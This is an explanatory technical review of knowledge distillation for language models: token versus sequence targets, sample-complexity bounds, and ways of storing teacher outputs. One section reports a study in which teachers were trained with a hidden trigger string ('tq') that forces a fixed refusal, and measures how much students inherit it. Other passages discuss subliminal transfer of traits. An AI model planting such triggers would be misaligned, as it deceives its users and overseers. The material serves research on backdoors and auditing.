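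Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, which is the limit of sampling as the temperature approaches zero. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared the calibration of students trained on the teacher's full distribution with that of students trained only on its top token at each position. A model is well calibrated if the tokens it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The students trained on top tokens were well calibrated when predicting the teacher's top token but poorly calibrated when predicting real text. The students trained on full distributions were underconfident about the teacher's top token. In the lunch example, a student that gives "soup" a probability of 1 is perfectly calibrated about the teacher's top token, but if the teacher's probabilities are accurate, the student is wrong about the next word three times in ten.

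### Why a narrower target can be easier

The effect of the decoding rule is clearest in an extreme case from translation. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation* (2019) used a student that predicts all the words of a translation at once, so no word can depend on the others. The teacher was an ordinary Transformer, and only the rule for decoding its translations changed.

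| Teacher's decoding rule | Variety of word choices in the training text | Student's BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 3.62 | 6.6 |
| Random sampling from the top 10 words | 2.41 | 14.6 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.96 | 18.9 |
| Beam search | 1.90 | 19.5 |

The middle column gives the estimated entropy of each source word's translations. This student did worse when trained on random samples from the teacher than on the original human translations, which gave it a score of 11.4. Another test in the same work shows why. The researchers trained both kinds of model on English sentences with translations in German, Spanish and French. The ordinary model kept to one language within each translation, while the all-at-once model mixed them. A model that cannot coordinate its words does much better when the translations it trains on are consistent.

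Ordinary language models can coordinate their words, so varied text should cause them far fewer problems. But a small model may still be unable to represent everything its teacher can write. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, studied this with points on a plane in place of text. The points came from eight separate clusters, and the student could represent only one bell-shaped cloud. When trained directly on the points, it centered its cloud on the empty space between the clusters. Cha and Cho then trained a teacher with four clouds and sharpened the probabilities of sampling from each until nearly all its samples came from the largest. A student trained on those samples fitted the clusters at the bottom of the plane well but did not cover the others.

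Cha and Cho measured this trade-off using precision and recall. Precision is the average log-probability that the true distribution gives to the student's samples. Recall is the average log-probability that the student gives to samples from the true distribution. With the sharpened teacher, precision improved from −20.3 to −0.7, while recall fell from −2.6 to −42.5. Precision also rose and recall fell when they distilled a language model with 360 million parameters into one with 135 million. Recall is the cross-entropy with its sign reversed, so the higher perplexity of Kim and Rush's student means lower recall.

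The best amount of sharpening depends on what the student is for, and even when the goal is better answers, more sharpening doesn't always help. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that student performance first rises and then falls as the teacher's sampling temperature increases. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that uses low-temperature samples for the teacher's most typical solutions and high-temperature samples for rarer ones.

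### Whole outputs against full distributions since 2016

Most recent distillation of language models uses text that the teacher wrote, according to *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026). This practice does not test the 2016 result, because the text is often randomly sampled and many developers cannot access the teacher's probabilities. Comparisons of the two levels give mixed results.

In translation, the better training method depends heavily on the student's size. In *Sentence-Level or Token-Level?*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained students of several sizes on four datasets. Training on the teacher's translations gave higher BLEU scores than token-level distillation for all seven students smaller than their teachers, by as much as 2.3 points. Token-level distillation scored higher for all five students larger than their teachers, though by no more than 0.1 on one dataset. In a second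 test, with one student per dataset, token-level distillation scored higher for all four students on the original text. When the researchers heavily corrupted the training text by deleting, replacing and swapping words, training on the teacher's translations scored higher for all four. They take this as evidence that the teacher's translations, the simpler target, suit harder learning problems.

In *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) weighed translation quality against the carbon emissions of training. Token-level methods generally offered the best balance for students with 65 million parameters, which often matched their larger teachers. At 16 million parameters, training on the teacher's translations became more competitive.

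Attieh and colleagues also tried general-purpose language models, distilling Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters into one with 0.6 billion. They scored the translations with COMET, a metric that relies on a trained model. For English to Spanish, token-level distillation led by 2.9 and 2.0 points with the two teachers. For English to Icelandic, it led by 7.4 points with the smaller teacher and trailed by 0.2 with the larger one. They trained each student only once, so the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. By their description, the student in the token-level method read the original translations from the dataset, so here too the text changed along with the labels.

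Outside translation, *TokAlign* (2025) reports a clear advantage of up to 4.4% for token-level distillation from a Qwen2 model to smaller Pythia models. The researchers first had to give the student and teacher a common vocabulary.

The comparison by Wang and colleagues is cleaner in one respect, because all their students trained on responses written by the teacher. The table gives average accuracy on reasoning, mathematics or programming tests. The first results column is for students that used the teacher's sampled tokens as labels, and the last is for students whose loss combined those labels with the teacher's full token probabilities.

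| Teacher and student | Sampled tokens | Full distributions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B to 3B | 51.0 | 52.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B to 1.5B | 54.2 | 53.1 | 55.0 |

Full distributions worked better in four of the six cases, including the two in which the student was smallest relative to its teacher. Translation shows the opposite pattern. One likely reason is the kind of text the student trains on. Fang and colleagues describe sequence-level distillation as compressing the teacher's behavior into simpler targets, which fits beam-search output. Random samples keep the teacher's variety, so a small student gets the noise of one-hot labels without the simplification.

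The combined loss scored best in every comparison, as it had for the smallest of Kim and Rush's students. Wang and colleagues found that adding sampled labels made the student fit the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but reduced the extra error when the student continued from its own text. They suggest that one-hot labels help where a single wrong token ruins the rest, such as a plus sign in a calculation, and that full distributions help where several words would be acceptable. In support of this, weighting the sampled labels more heavily where the teacher was confident gave an average of 53.8 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. Reversing the rule gave 51.8, no better than full distributions alone.

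The students trained on sampled labels alone also became more confident than those trained on full distributions. With fresh samples and enough capacity, the two groups of students should agree, because the average gradients are equal. Wang and colleagues attribute such differences to finite data and limited capacity. So a student's sharper distribution does not prove that its teacher's text came from greedy decoding or beam search.

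Borkar and colleagues used greedy decoding with modern language models. Their teacher, a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, continued the first 50 tokens of each of a million web texts, and a student with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the results. The student beat a model of the same size trained on the original texts, scoring 56.7% against 51.9% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They did not report these scores for a student trained on full distributions, so the experiment doesn't show which method produces a more capable student.

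Borkar and colleagues compared what two students memorized, one trained on the teacher's greedy output and the other on its full distributions. They counted a text as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly under greedy decoding. Both students memorized 0.07% of texts, less than half the rate of a same-size model trained on the original texts. Of the texts that the teacher had memorized but the same-size model had not, the student trained on greedy output memorized 50 and the student trained on full distributions memorized 18. By definition, every passage that the teacher had memorized in this sense appears word for word in its greedy continuations.

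## How many samples it takes to recover a distribution

A student can recover the teacher's whole distribution from enough random samples, but not from any number of the teacher's most likely outputs. Estimating the probability of every token takes an enormous number of samples. Deciding which of a few known distributions produced a text can take far fewer, even when the distributions are almost identical.

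### Three rates for three forms of release

Zhao and Zhu (2023), in *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, worked out how many samples a student needs to estimate a teacher's probabilities. Their teacher is a table that gives the probability of each of $A$ labels for each of $S$ inputs. For a language model, the inputs are prefixes and the labels are tokens. The student receives $n$ random examples, each containing an input, a label the teacher sampled for it and, in some forms of release, probabilities from the teacher. Zhao and Zhu assume nothing about the numbers in the table, so the student has to learn roughly $S\times A$ of them separately.

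They measure the student's error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i|p_i-q_i|$$

The distance between the teacher (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the student (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) in the lunch example is half of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.2. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. Here that set contains only "soup". The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. The overall error is the average distance over inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs.

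| What the student receives with each input | Error in the worst case | To halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled label | $\sqrt{SA/n}$ | 4 times the samples |
| One sampled label and its probability | $SA/n$ | 2 times the samples |
| The full distribution | $S/n$ | 2 times the samples |

These rates omit constants and logarithmic factors. For each form of release, some method achieves the rate for every teacher, and no method can beat it for every teacher.

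With sampled labels alone, the student's natural estimate of a token's probability after a given prefix is the fraction of the $n$ draws that produced it. For a token with probability $p_i$, this fraction has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/n}$. Half the sum of these errors over a vocabulary of $A$ tokens is at most $\frac12\sqrt{A/n}$. The sum is largest when all the tokens are about equally likely, because the draws are then spread over the whole vocabulary. With $S$ equally common prefixes, each gets only $n/S$ draws, so $A/n$ becomes $SA/n$. The hardest teacher in the proof has an almost uniform distribution in which the tokens are paired and one token in each pair is slightly more likely than the other, but the difference is too small for the counts to reliably show which.

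If each sampled token comes with its probability, the student knows that token's probability exactly after one draw. The only remaining error is in the tokens that have not appeared. A token with probability $x$ stays unseen through $n$ draws with probability $(1-x)^n$, so it adds $x(1-x)^n$ to the expected probability of the unseen tokens. This is largest when $x$ is about $1/n$, and then equals about $0.37/n$. Common tokens add little because they soon turn up, and very rare ones add little because they hardly matter. All $A$ tokens together add at most $0.37A/n$, so the error falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. (One obvious way to use these probabilities in the loss teaches the student the wrong distribution, however.)

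With full distributions, the student learns all the next-token probabilities for a prefix the first time it sees that prefix, so the remaining error comes from prefixes it has never seen. Applying the argument about unseen tokens to prefixes shows that this error is at most $0.37S/n$, regardless of vocabulary size.

To see the size of these differences, take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a target error of 0.1, and ignore constants.

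| | Sampled tokens | Sampled tokens with their probabilities | Full distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prefix | 10 million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1,000 prefixes | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10,000 |

The constants in Zhao and Zhu's proofs reduce the first two figures for a single prefix to 2.5 million and about 440,000, which does not change the conclusion. Treating a whole response as one label would require far more samples, because the ten-word sequences in Kim and Rush's vocabulary alone would make $A$ about $10^{47}$.

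### Nearly certain teachers

The worst case for sampled labels requires a teacher that spreads its probability widely. Zhao and Zhu also prove a better bound for teachers that do not:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\xi SA}{n}}+\frac{S}{n}$$

Here $\xi$ is twice the largest total probability that the teacher gives to labels other than its top one at any input. If the teacher gives its top token a probability of at least 0.99 after every prefix, $\xi$ is at most 0.02, and the first term reaches the same error with 50 times fewer samples. If the teacher is certain everywhere, a single sampled token after a prefix reveals the full distribution there, so $\xi$ is zero and only $S/n$ remains.

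Language models are often, but not always, this certain. In chain-of-thought text, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found an entropy below 0.01 at just over half the tokens and above 0.672 at 20% of them. With two candidate tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means one has a probability of nearly 0.999, while 0.672 is close to an even split. The bound uses the least certain input, so one open-ended prefix is enough to make $\xi$ large. An intermediate step of the proof uses the average over inputs instead of the maximum. With the average, the first term requires at most half as many samples if the teacher is certain at half the prefixes.

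### Simulations

Zhao and Zhu checked the rates by simulation. One teacher had 100 inputs and 25 labels. For each input, it gave half the probability to one label and spread the other half evenly over all 25. The students started with uniform guesses. Averaged over 100 runs, the student given full distributions did best, followed by the one given sampled labels and their probabilities, then the one given only sampled labels.

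The two students given probabilities learned this teacher much faster than the worst-case rates suggest. Their errors fell exponentially because the teacher gave every label a probability of at least 0.02, so each label soon appeared. Similarly, each of the 100 inputs has only a 0.004% chance of not appearing in 1,000 examples.

To reproduce the worst-case rates, Zhao and Zhu had to design a different teacher for each form of release and make it harder to learn as $n$ grew. For sampled labels, they did this by shrinking the difference between the paired tokens. Over 64,000 runs at each setting, the error fell as $1/\sqrt n$ for sampled labels and as $1/n$ for the two forms that include probabilities, as the theory predicts. For any fixed teacher that is not completely certain, the error still falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with labels alone, but it eventually falls much faster than $1/n$ with the other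 two forms.

### Tokens that never appear

A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 draws ($(1-0.0001)^{10000} \approx 0.37$). Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 46,000 draws. Until the token appears, the samples look as they would if top-p sampling had removed it.

Most of a large vocabulary may be in this position. Suppose 50,000 tokens share 5% of the probability equally, so each has a probability of one in a million. About 500 of the 10,000 draws will come from this group, and nearly all will be different tokens, so the student will see about 1% of the group. If it estimates probabilities from counts, it will give each token drawn once a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high, and give the undrawn tokens zero. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that these tokens matter to a student despite their small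 total probability.

The total variation distance is forgiving here, since missing a token with a probability of 0.0001 adds no more than 0.0001 to the error. The KL divergence is infinite if the student gives zero probability to a token that the teacher can produce. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a real student's divergence stays finite, but it can still be large. Van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven (2025), in *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability*, measured how much harder this makes the problem. With $K$ possible outcomes and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, the best achievable squared total variation distance is of order

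$$\frac{K+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

This agrees with the $\sqrt{A/n}$ for a single prefix. For the KL divergence, the $\ln(1/\delta)$ term grows by a factor of $\ln K$, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 tokens. The optimal rate is known up to a factor of $\ln\ln K$ on the other term. The extra difficulty comes entirely from very rare outcomes. If every outcome has a probability of at least roughly $\ln(K/\delta)/n$, simple counting achieves the same rate for the KL divergence as for squared total variation. With 100,000 tokens, 10 million draws and a 5% failure probability, that threshold is about 1.5 in a million.

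Samples can also miss tokens because the student generates them, as in on-policy distillation. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) examined positions where the teacher's top token was not among the student's 16 most likely tokens. At 95.5% of these positions, the teacher's top token had less than a 1% chance of appearing in four draws from the student, which means the student gave it a probability below about 1 in 400. Using the teacher's probabilities to correct the student at the positions with the largest shortfalls raised its average score over eight attempts from 6.9 to 18.3. Text written by the teacher avoids this particular problem because the teacher produces its own top token most often.

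### Choosing between known distributions

Now suppose the student does not need to estimate all the teacher's probabilities. It already knows two complete distributions, $p$ and $q$, and only has to decide which of them produced the samples. The number of samples required then depends on the squared Hellinger distance between them:

$$d_{\mathrm H}^2(p,q)=\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2$$

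*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) states that telling two distributions apart with an error rate below one in ten takes $1/d_{\mathrm H}^2$ samples, up to a constant factor, where $d_{\mathrm H}$ is the Hellinger distance between them. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends this result to cases where the two kinds of mistake have different allowed rates. Vocabulary size does not appear in the formula.

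The following numbers are invented for illustration. A teacher with a certain trait gives one token a probability of 0.0012 at every position, while the same teacher without the trait gives it 0.0010. The other tokens' probabilities shrink slightly, in proportion, to make room. Each time the token appears, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the trait rises by $\log 1.2$, or 0.182. Each time another token appears, it falls by 0.0002. If the teacher does have the trait, the average change per token is

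$$0.0012\log\frac{0.0012}{0.0010}+0.9988\log\frac{0.9988}{0.9990}\approx 0.00002$$

The KL divergence between the two distributions is the average evidence each token provides for telling them apart, measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A single token provides almost no evidence, but 300,000 tokens provide 5 to 6 nats on average, which multiplies the odds by a few hundred.

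Counting how often the token appears gives the same result. In 300,000 tokens, it should appear about 360 times if the teacher has the trait and 300 times if it doesn't, with standard deviations of about 19 and 17. Someone who concluded that the teacher had the trait whenever the count was above 330 would be wrong about one time in twenty, whether or not the teacher had it. The Hellinger formula gives about 110,000 tokens, the same order of magnitude.

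The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.0002. Estimating all the probabilities in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens to that accuracy would take about 2.5 trillion samples under the $\sqrt{A/n}$ rate. The student can choose between the two distributions with a few hundred thousand samples, because the choice is a single yes-or-no question about a token identified in advance.

### More than two candidates

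The number of tokens needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If a thousand alternatives were each as easy to rule out as the one in the example, reaching the same confidence would take another 6.9 nats ($\ln 1000$), or about 370,000 more tokens. For a million alternatives, it would take 13.8 more nats than for one.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, prove a general result of this kind for text. The student must be one of $M$ candidates, and the teacher need not be among them. From $n$ texts written by the teacher, along with the probability of each token, a suitable method picks a candidate whose reverse KL divergence over whole texts is at most of order

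$$B\left(L^\star+\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

Here $L^\star$ is the divergence of the best candidate and $\delta$ is the allowed failure probability. The result assumes that no candidate gives any text more than $e^B$ times the probability the teacher does. $B$ can grow with the length of the texts, but the vocabulary size does not appear in the rate. Having the teacher's full distributions would not improve this worst-case rate, though it could help when the student writes the text. If the teacher then gives only the probabilities of the tokens the student picked, the worst-case error can be larger by a factor of up to about the vocabulary size, because the student may never pick the token needed to tell the candidates apart.

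This result and Zhao and Zhu's finding that full distributions help by a factor of $A$ or more concern different students, so they do not conflict. An unrestricted table can be treated as a very large set of candidates. If each of the $S\times A$ probabilities could take any of 100 values, there would be $100^{SA}$ possible tables, and the natural logarithm of that number is about $4.6SA$. The vocabulary size therefore enters through $\ln M$, and a KL divergence of order $SA/n$ corresponds to a total variation distance of order $\sqrt{SA/n}$, the rate for sampled labels. Although the worst-case rates are equal, full distributions can still help with some sets of candidates, and they help a great deal with the unrestricted table.

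Auditors face a related problem when checking whether a commercial provider is serving the model it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two sets of samples, one from a trusted copy of the model and one from the provider. With $m$ prompts, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and completions of up to $L$ tokens, there are $mV^L$ possible prompt–completion pairs, which is too many to estimate a distribution over. A useful test must therefore need few samples relative to the vocabulary size and completion length. This is harder than the trait example because the auditor does not know in advance what a substituted model would do differently.

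### One behavior from 3,000 responses

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, measured how much of a single behavior a student can learn from a small amount of text. They trained teachers to give a fixed refusal whenever a request contained the string "tq", then trained smaller students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. One group learned from the teacher's responses and full next-token probabilities, and another from the responses alone. A third group had no teacher and learned from human-written responses to the ordinary prompts and the same fixed refusal for the 150 containing "tq".

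The researchers measured how specific the behavior was to "tq" by taking the refusal rate for that string and subtracting the average rate for six other two-letter strings. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, a 0.5-billion-parameter student and the string at the end of the request, this difference was 0.013 without a teacher, 0.398 with the teacher's text and 0.513 with its text and probabilities. The text alone therefore recovered 77% of the teacher's contribution. With Llama models and the string at a random place in the request, it recovered about half.

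In the Qwen setting, the students refused requests containing "tq" about 10% of the time without a teacher, 62% with the teacher's text, and 95% with both the text and the token probabilities. Three thousand responses are far too few to estimate a teacher's whole distribution, but they were enough to teach much of this behavior. However, the refusal appeared word for word in the training data of all three groups, so it was not a hidden trait.

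The gap between the group with no teacher and the one with only the teacher's text is harder to explain. Both saw the same refusals, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 responses, which had nothing to do with the trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student of the same family could learn the teacher's style more easily than human writing, and so had more capacity left for the refusals. The average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human responses.

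### Pooling evidence across prefixes

The calculation with 0.0010 and 0.0012 combined evidence from 300,000 positions. In real text, nearly all of those positions have different prefixes, so whether a student can combine their evidence depends on how its parameters connect one prefix with another.

If a student initially gives the token a probability of 0.0010, training on text from the teacher with the trait raises the token's logit by an average of 0.0002 per position, the difference between the teacher's probability and the student's. The noise at a single position has a standard deviation of about 0.035, more than 170 times as large. If one parameter raises the token's logit after every prefix, the pushes add up to 60 over 300,000 positions, while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of positions and reaches about 19. If each prefix has its own parameter, each parameter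 receives only one push, which is too small to distinguish from the noise.

The trait can favor different tokens in different contexts, such as making "7" slightly more likely after one prefix and "42" after another. The evidence still accumulates as long as a single change to the student's weights would produce all of these shifts. Some evidence suggests that traits can take this form. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that subliminal learning worked mainly through one vector added to the student's internal activations, and only under low-rank training.

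Even then, the 5 to 6 nats measure the evidence in the text, and a student model may not use all of it. The calculation assumes an observer who knows both distributions and compares them perfectly. Gradient descent starts without a list of candidate traits, and it fits many other parameters to the same noisy samples.

### Related prefixes and trained students

In Zhao and Zhu's table, the inputs are unrelated, so seeing what follows "For lunch she had a bowl of" doesn't help the student predict what follows "For dinner he had a bowl of". Long prefixes almost never repeat, so $S$ would be larger than any realistic $n$, and even the $S/n$ rate for full distributions would give no useful guarantee. Real students predict text after new prefixes quite well, so they must use connections between prefixes that the table leaves out.

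Zhao and Zhu acknowledge that very large sets of inputs and labels need a theory of models with shared parameters. They sketch one for log-linear models, in which each label's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of $d$ features, with the same weights for all inputs. They prove that the total variation distance between two such models is at most a constant times the distance between their weights. They conjecture that the error in the weights is at least of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ with sampled labels, and $d/n$ when the labels' probabilities are available. Here $d$ takes the place of $SA$. A trait that amounts to one shared change would correspond to $d=1$.

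Modern language models seem to have a good deal of shared structure. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, built matrices from models' logits for many combinations of prompts and responses. The matrices had a low approximate rank, meaning that a few rows, combined in different proportions, can closely reproduce all the others. For example, a table with 1,000 rows, 100,000 columns and a rank of 10 takes about a million numbers to describe instead of 100 million. The researchers could also generate a response to one prompt by combining the model's outputs for unrelated or nonsensical prompts. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) formally defines the low-rank property for use in learning theory.

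*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when a student with shared parameters cannot represent the teacher exactly, ordinary next-token training can produce a model whose generated text gets worse as it gets longer. This does not happen when the student can represent the teacher. An unrestricted table can represent any teacher, so Zhao and Zhu's rates do not include this kind of error.

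Their bounds also leave out what the student knows before distillation, a limitation they acknowledge. A student that has already learned to predict text starts with reasonable probabilities for most tokens, including rare ones that never appear in the teacher's samples. In many experiments on subliminal learning, the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher from before the teacher acquired a trait, so the two models' distributions differ only in what the trait changed.

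## Between one token and the whole vocabulary

A developer who runs the teacher can record anything from one sampled token to the full distribution at each position. The full distribution takes a lot of space. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and *Sparse Logit Sampling* estimates that storing all their probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take about 128 petabytes, or one byte per probability. The text itself would take three terabytes at three bytes per token.

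Storing the teacher's output means that the teacher only has to run once, and a family of students can then train on cheaper machines that never load it. Developers have therefore looked for ways to store less of this output, but some of these methods teach the student a different distribution from the teacher's.

### Keeping the largest probabilities

The simplest way to save space is to keep only the $k$ largest probabilities at each position. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a study of continued pretraining, does this because full logits are too large to store and transfer. At any one position, this choice of $k$ tokens minimizes the total variation distance from the teacher's distribution. If the kept tokens have a total probability of $a$, rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives a distance of $1-a$, which is smallest when $a$ is largest.

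The problem is that the error has the same direction at every position. Let $K$ be the set of kept tokens, and let $p^K_j$ equal the teacher's probability $p_j$ for tokens in $K$ and zero for all others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's logits is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}=\Big(\sum_{i\in K}p_i\Big)q_j-p^K_j$$

With the full distribution, the sum in brackets is 1 and the gradient is $q_j-p_j$, as before. In the lunch example with $k=2$, the sum is 0.9. A student that already matches the teacher should receive a gradient of zero, but it receives −0.07 for "soup", −0.02 for "rice" and 0.09 for "noodles". Training therefore raises the first two probabilities and lowers the third until they reach 0.78, 0.22 and 0, and more data does not correct this.

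Several methods keep the teacher's top $k$ tokens and compensate for the probability lost by dropping the rest. *Sparse Logit Sampling* tested three of them on students with 300 million parameters, using a teacher with 3 billion. With the top 50 tokens and no compensation, the student's loss on web text was 2.80. Spreading the missing probability evenly over the other tokens fixed the student's calibration but raised the loss to 2.85, because the teacher's probabilities for those tokens are far from even.

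Treating all the missing tokens as one extra token worked better, with a loss of 2.77. The student then learns that everything except "soup" and "rice" should have a total probability of 0.1, and the kept tokens receive the same gradient as under full distillation. The loss doesn't specify how to divide the 0.1, so the student keeps its own proportions. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026), on software engineering agents, describes a working system that stores 64 tokens and one bucket for the rest. Its records for 0.31 billion positions take 56 gigabytes, or about 180 bytes per position.

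The third repair gives the missing probability to the token that came next in the corpus. It reached a loss of 2.76 with 50 tokens and 2.75 with 100, equal to full distillation at two decimal places. But part of the student's target then comes from human text rather than the teacher.

Truncation can also keep training from converging reliably. In preliminary runs for *Distilling Sequential Computation in Transformer Language Models* (2026), training converged reliably with the full vocabulary but not with any of the truncated targets.

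### Counting random draws

*Sparse Logit Sampling* instead draws tokens at random from the teacher's distribution at each position, counts the repeats and uses the fractions as the target. Fifty draws from the lunch distribution might produce 33 soups, 12 rices and 5 noodles, for a target of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Another fifty would give slightly different fractions, but averaged over many sets, the fractions approach the teacher's distribution. The expected gradient is therefore the same as with full probabilities. This is also true of a single sampled token, but the variance with fifty draws is fifty times smaller.

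Like any estimate from counts, a rare token's target is right on average, although it is too high when the token appears and zero when it doesn't. Top-$k$ storage would always set the target to zero.

The method needs little storage. A token's identity takes 17 bits and its count out of fifty samples takes 7, so each distinct token fits in three bytes. Twelve distinct tokens per position take 36 bytes, or 36 terabytes for a trillion positions. The full distributions would take about 3,500 times as much.

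To compare the methods, the researchers trained the 300-million-parameter students on 10 billion tokens of web text. The loss is the students' average cross-entropy on web text.

| What the student received at each position | Loss |
|---|---|
| The corpus's next token, no teacher | 2.81 |
| Top 12 probabilities | 2.87 |
| Top 50 | 2.80 |
| Top 300 | 2.76 |
| Random draws, 2.4 distinct tokens on average | 2.77 |
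| Random draws, about 12 distinct tokens | 2.75 |
| Full distribution | 2.75 |

A student trained on the teacher's top 12 probabilities did worse than one trained without a teacher, while a student trained on random draws with the same number of distinct tokens matched one trained on the full distribution. Calibration error, the gap between a student's confidence and its accuracy, averaged 4.7 percentage points with the top 12, 0.8 with random draws and 0.7 with the full distribution.

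The researchers also compared the gradients, using a student trained on full distributions and one batch of text. The gradient from random draws with 12 distinct tokens was within 4 degrees of the full gradient and had the same length. The gradient from the top 12 tokens was 58 degrees off and 2.4 times as long, and even with the top 300 it was 30 degrees off. A batch in these experiments contained about a million positions, enough for most of the sampling noise to cancel, while the top-$k$ errors add up across positions.

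These results do not show that one sampled token is as good as the full distribution, because none of the reported students trained on a single teacher draw per position. The closest had 2.4 distinct tokens on average, and its loss of 2.77 recovered two thirds of the improvement from full distillation. Collecting 12 distinct tokens takes more than 12 draws, because common tokens repeat. The researchers' implementation used 50 draws, and the repeat counts carry much of the information. The student without a teacher learned from the next token in the corpus, which a person usually wrote, so the difference between its loss of 2.81 and the 2.75 from full distillation measures the value of having a teacher.

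### A larger teacher and student

In a second experiment, the same researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to teach 3-billion-parameter students on 100 billion tokens. The table also gives the students' average scores on standard benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning to follow instructions.

| What the student received | Loss | Calibration error | Benchmarks | After instruction tuning |
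|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.37 | 0.3% | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Top 12 | 2.50 | 4.7% | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Top 50 | 2.40 | 1.8% | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| Random draws, 12 distinct tokens | 2.35 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Full distribution | 2.34 | 0.2% | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The top-12 student had the worst loss by a wide margin but still beat the student with no teacher on the benchmarks. Kim and Rush's translation students showed a similar pattern. A model can learn good first choices from a distorted distribution, so benchmark scores alone understate how much top-$k$ storage changes what the student learns.

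After instruction tuning, students trained on random draws from the teacher's probabilities scored a point higher than those trained on the full distributions. The two methods have equal expected gradients, so the theory doesn't predict this advantage. The researchers suggest that noise in the teacher's probabilities may help, as it has in some earlier work.

Longer training reduced the benefit of a teacher for the 300-million-parameter student. After 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, the loss was 2.48 whether the student trained with no teacher, random draws or full distributions. Both distilled students still scored 46.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 45.0 for the student with no teacher.

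Stored probabilities are valid only for the prefix that produced them. In an early version of the experiment, the researchers shuffled the documents differently for the teacher and the student, so the same document followed different unrelated text in each model's input. The student then got only 79% of the improvement that a live teacher provided. Using the same order and longer teacher prefixes raised this to 96%.

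### Storing the teacher's last hidden state

A developer with access to the teacher's weights can store something smaller than the full distribution and lose almost nothing. A language model's last layer computes all the logits from a vector $g$ of a few thousand numbers, called the final hidden state:

$$z=Ug+b$$

The matrix $U$ and the vector $b$ are the same at every position, so *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) recommends storing the state $g$ and recomputing the logits during training. A state with 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes at two bytes each, or about 8 petabytes for a trillion positions. That is a sixteenth of the space needed for the full distributions, but over 200 times that needed for random draws. The same 8,192 bytes would hold the top 1,365 probabilities at six bytes per token.

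Because of the same structure, revealing only some of a teacher's probabilities can be enough to reveal the rest. If the hidden state has $d$ numbers and the student's developer knows $U$ and $b$, $d+1$ log-probabilities are generally enough to work out the whole distribution. Each gives one linear equation, and the unknowns are the $d$ numbers in $g$ and the constant that softmax removes. A customer who doesn't have the teacher's weights can't do this calculation directly.

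### When only the sampled token's probability is known

An interface may return each sampled token along with its probability, but nothing about the alternatives. It seems natural to weight the loss by that probability, since the full cross-entropy also multiplies each log-probability by $p_i$:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}p(y_t)\log q(y_t)$$

Zhao and Zhu prove that this teaches the student the wrong distribution. Tokens drawn from the teacher already appear in proportion to their probabilities, so the extra weight counts each probability twice. With enough samples from one prefix, the student's best answer is

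$$q_i=\frac{p_i^2}{\sum_j p_j^2}$$

In the lunch example, the student learns probabilities of 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 would teach. The total variation distance from the teacher is 0.21 and does not shrink with more data. In Zhao and Zhu's simulations, the student trained with this loss did not converge to the teacher, but the other students did. The weighted loss is harmless only if the teacher is completely certain or gives every token the same probability.

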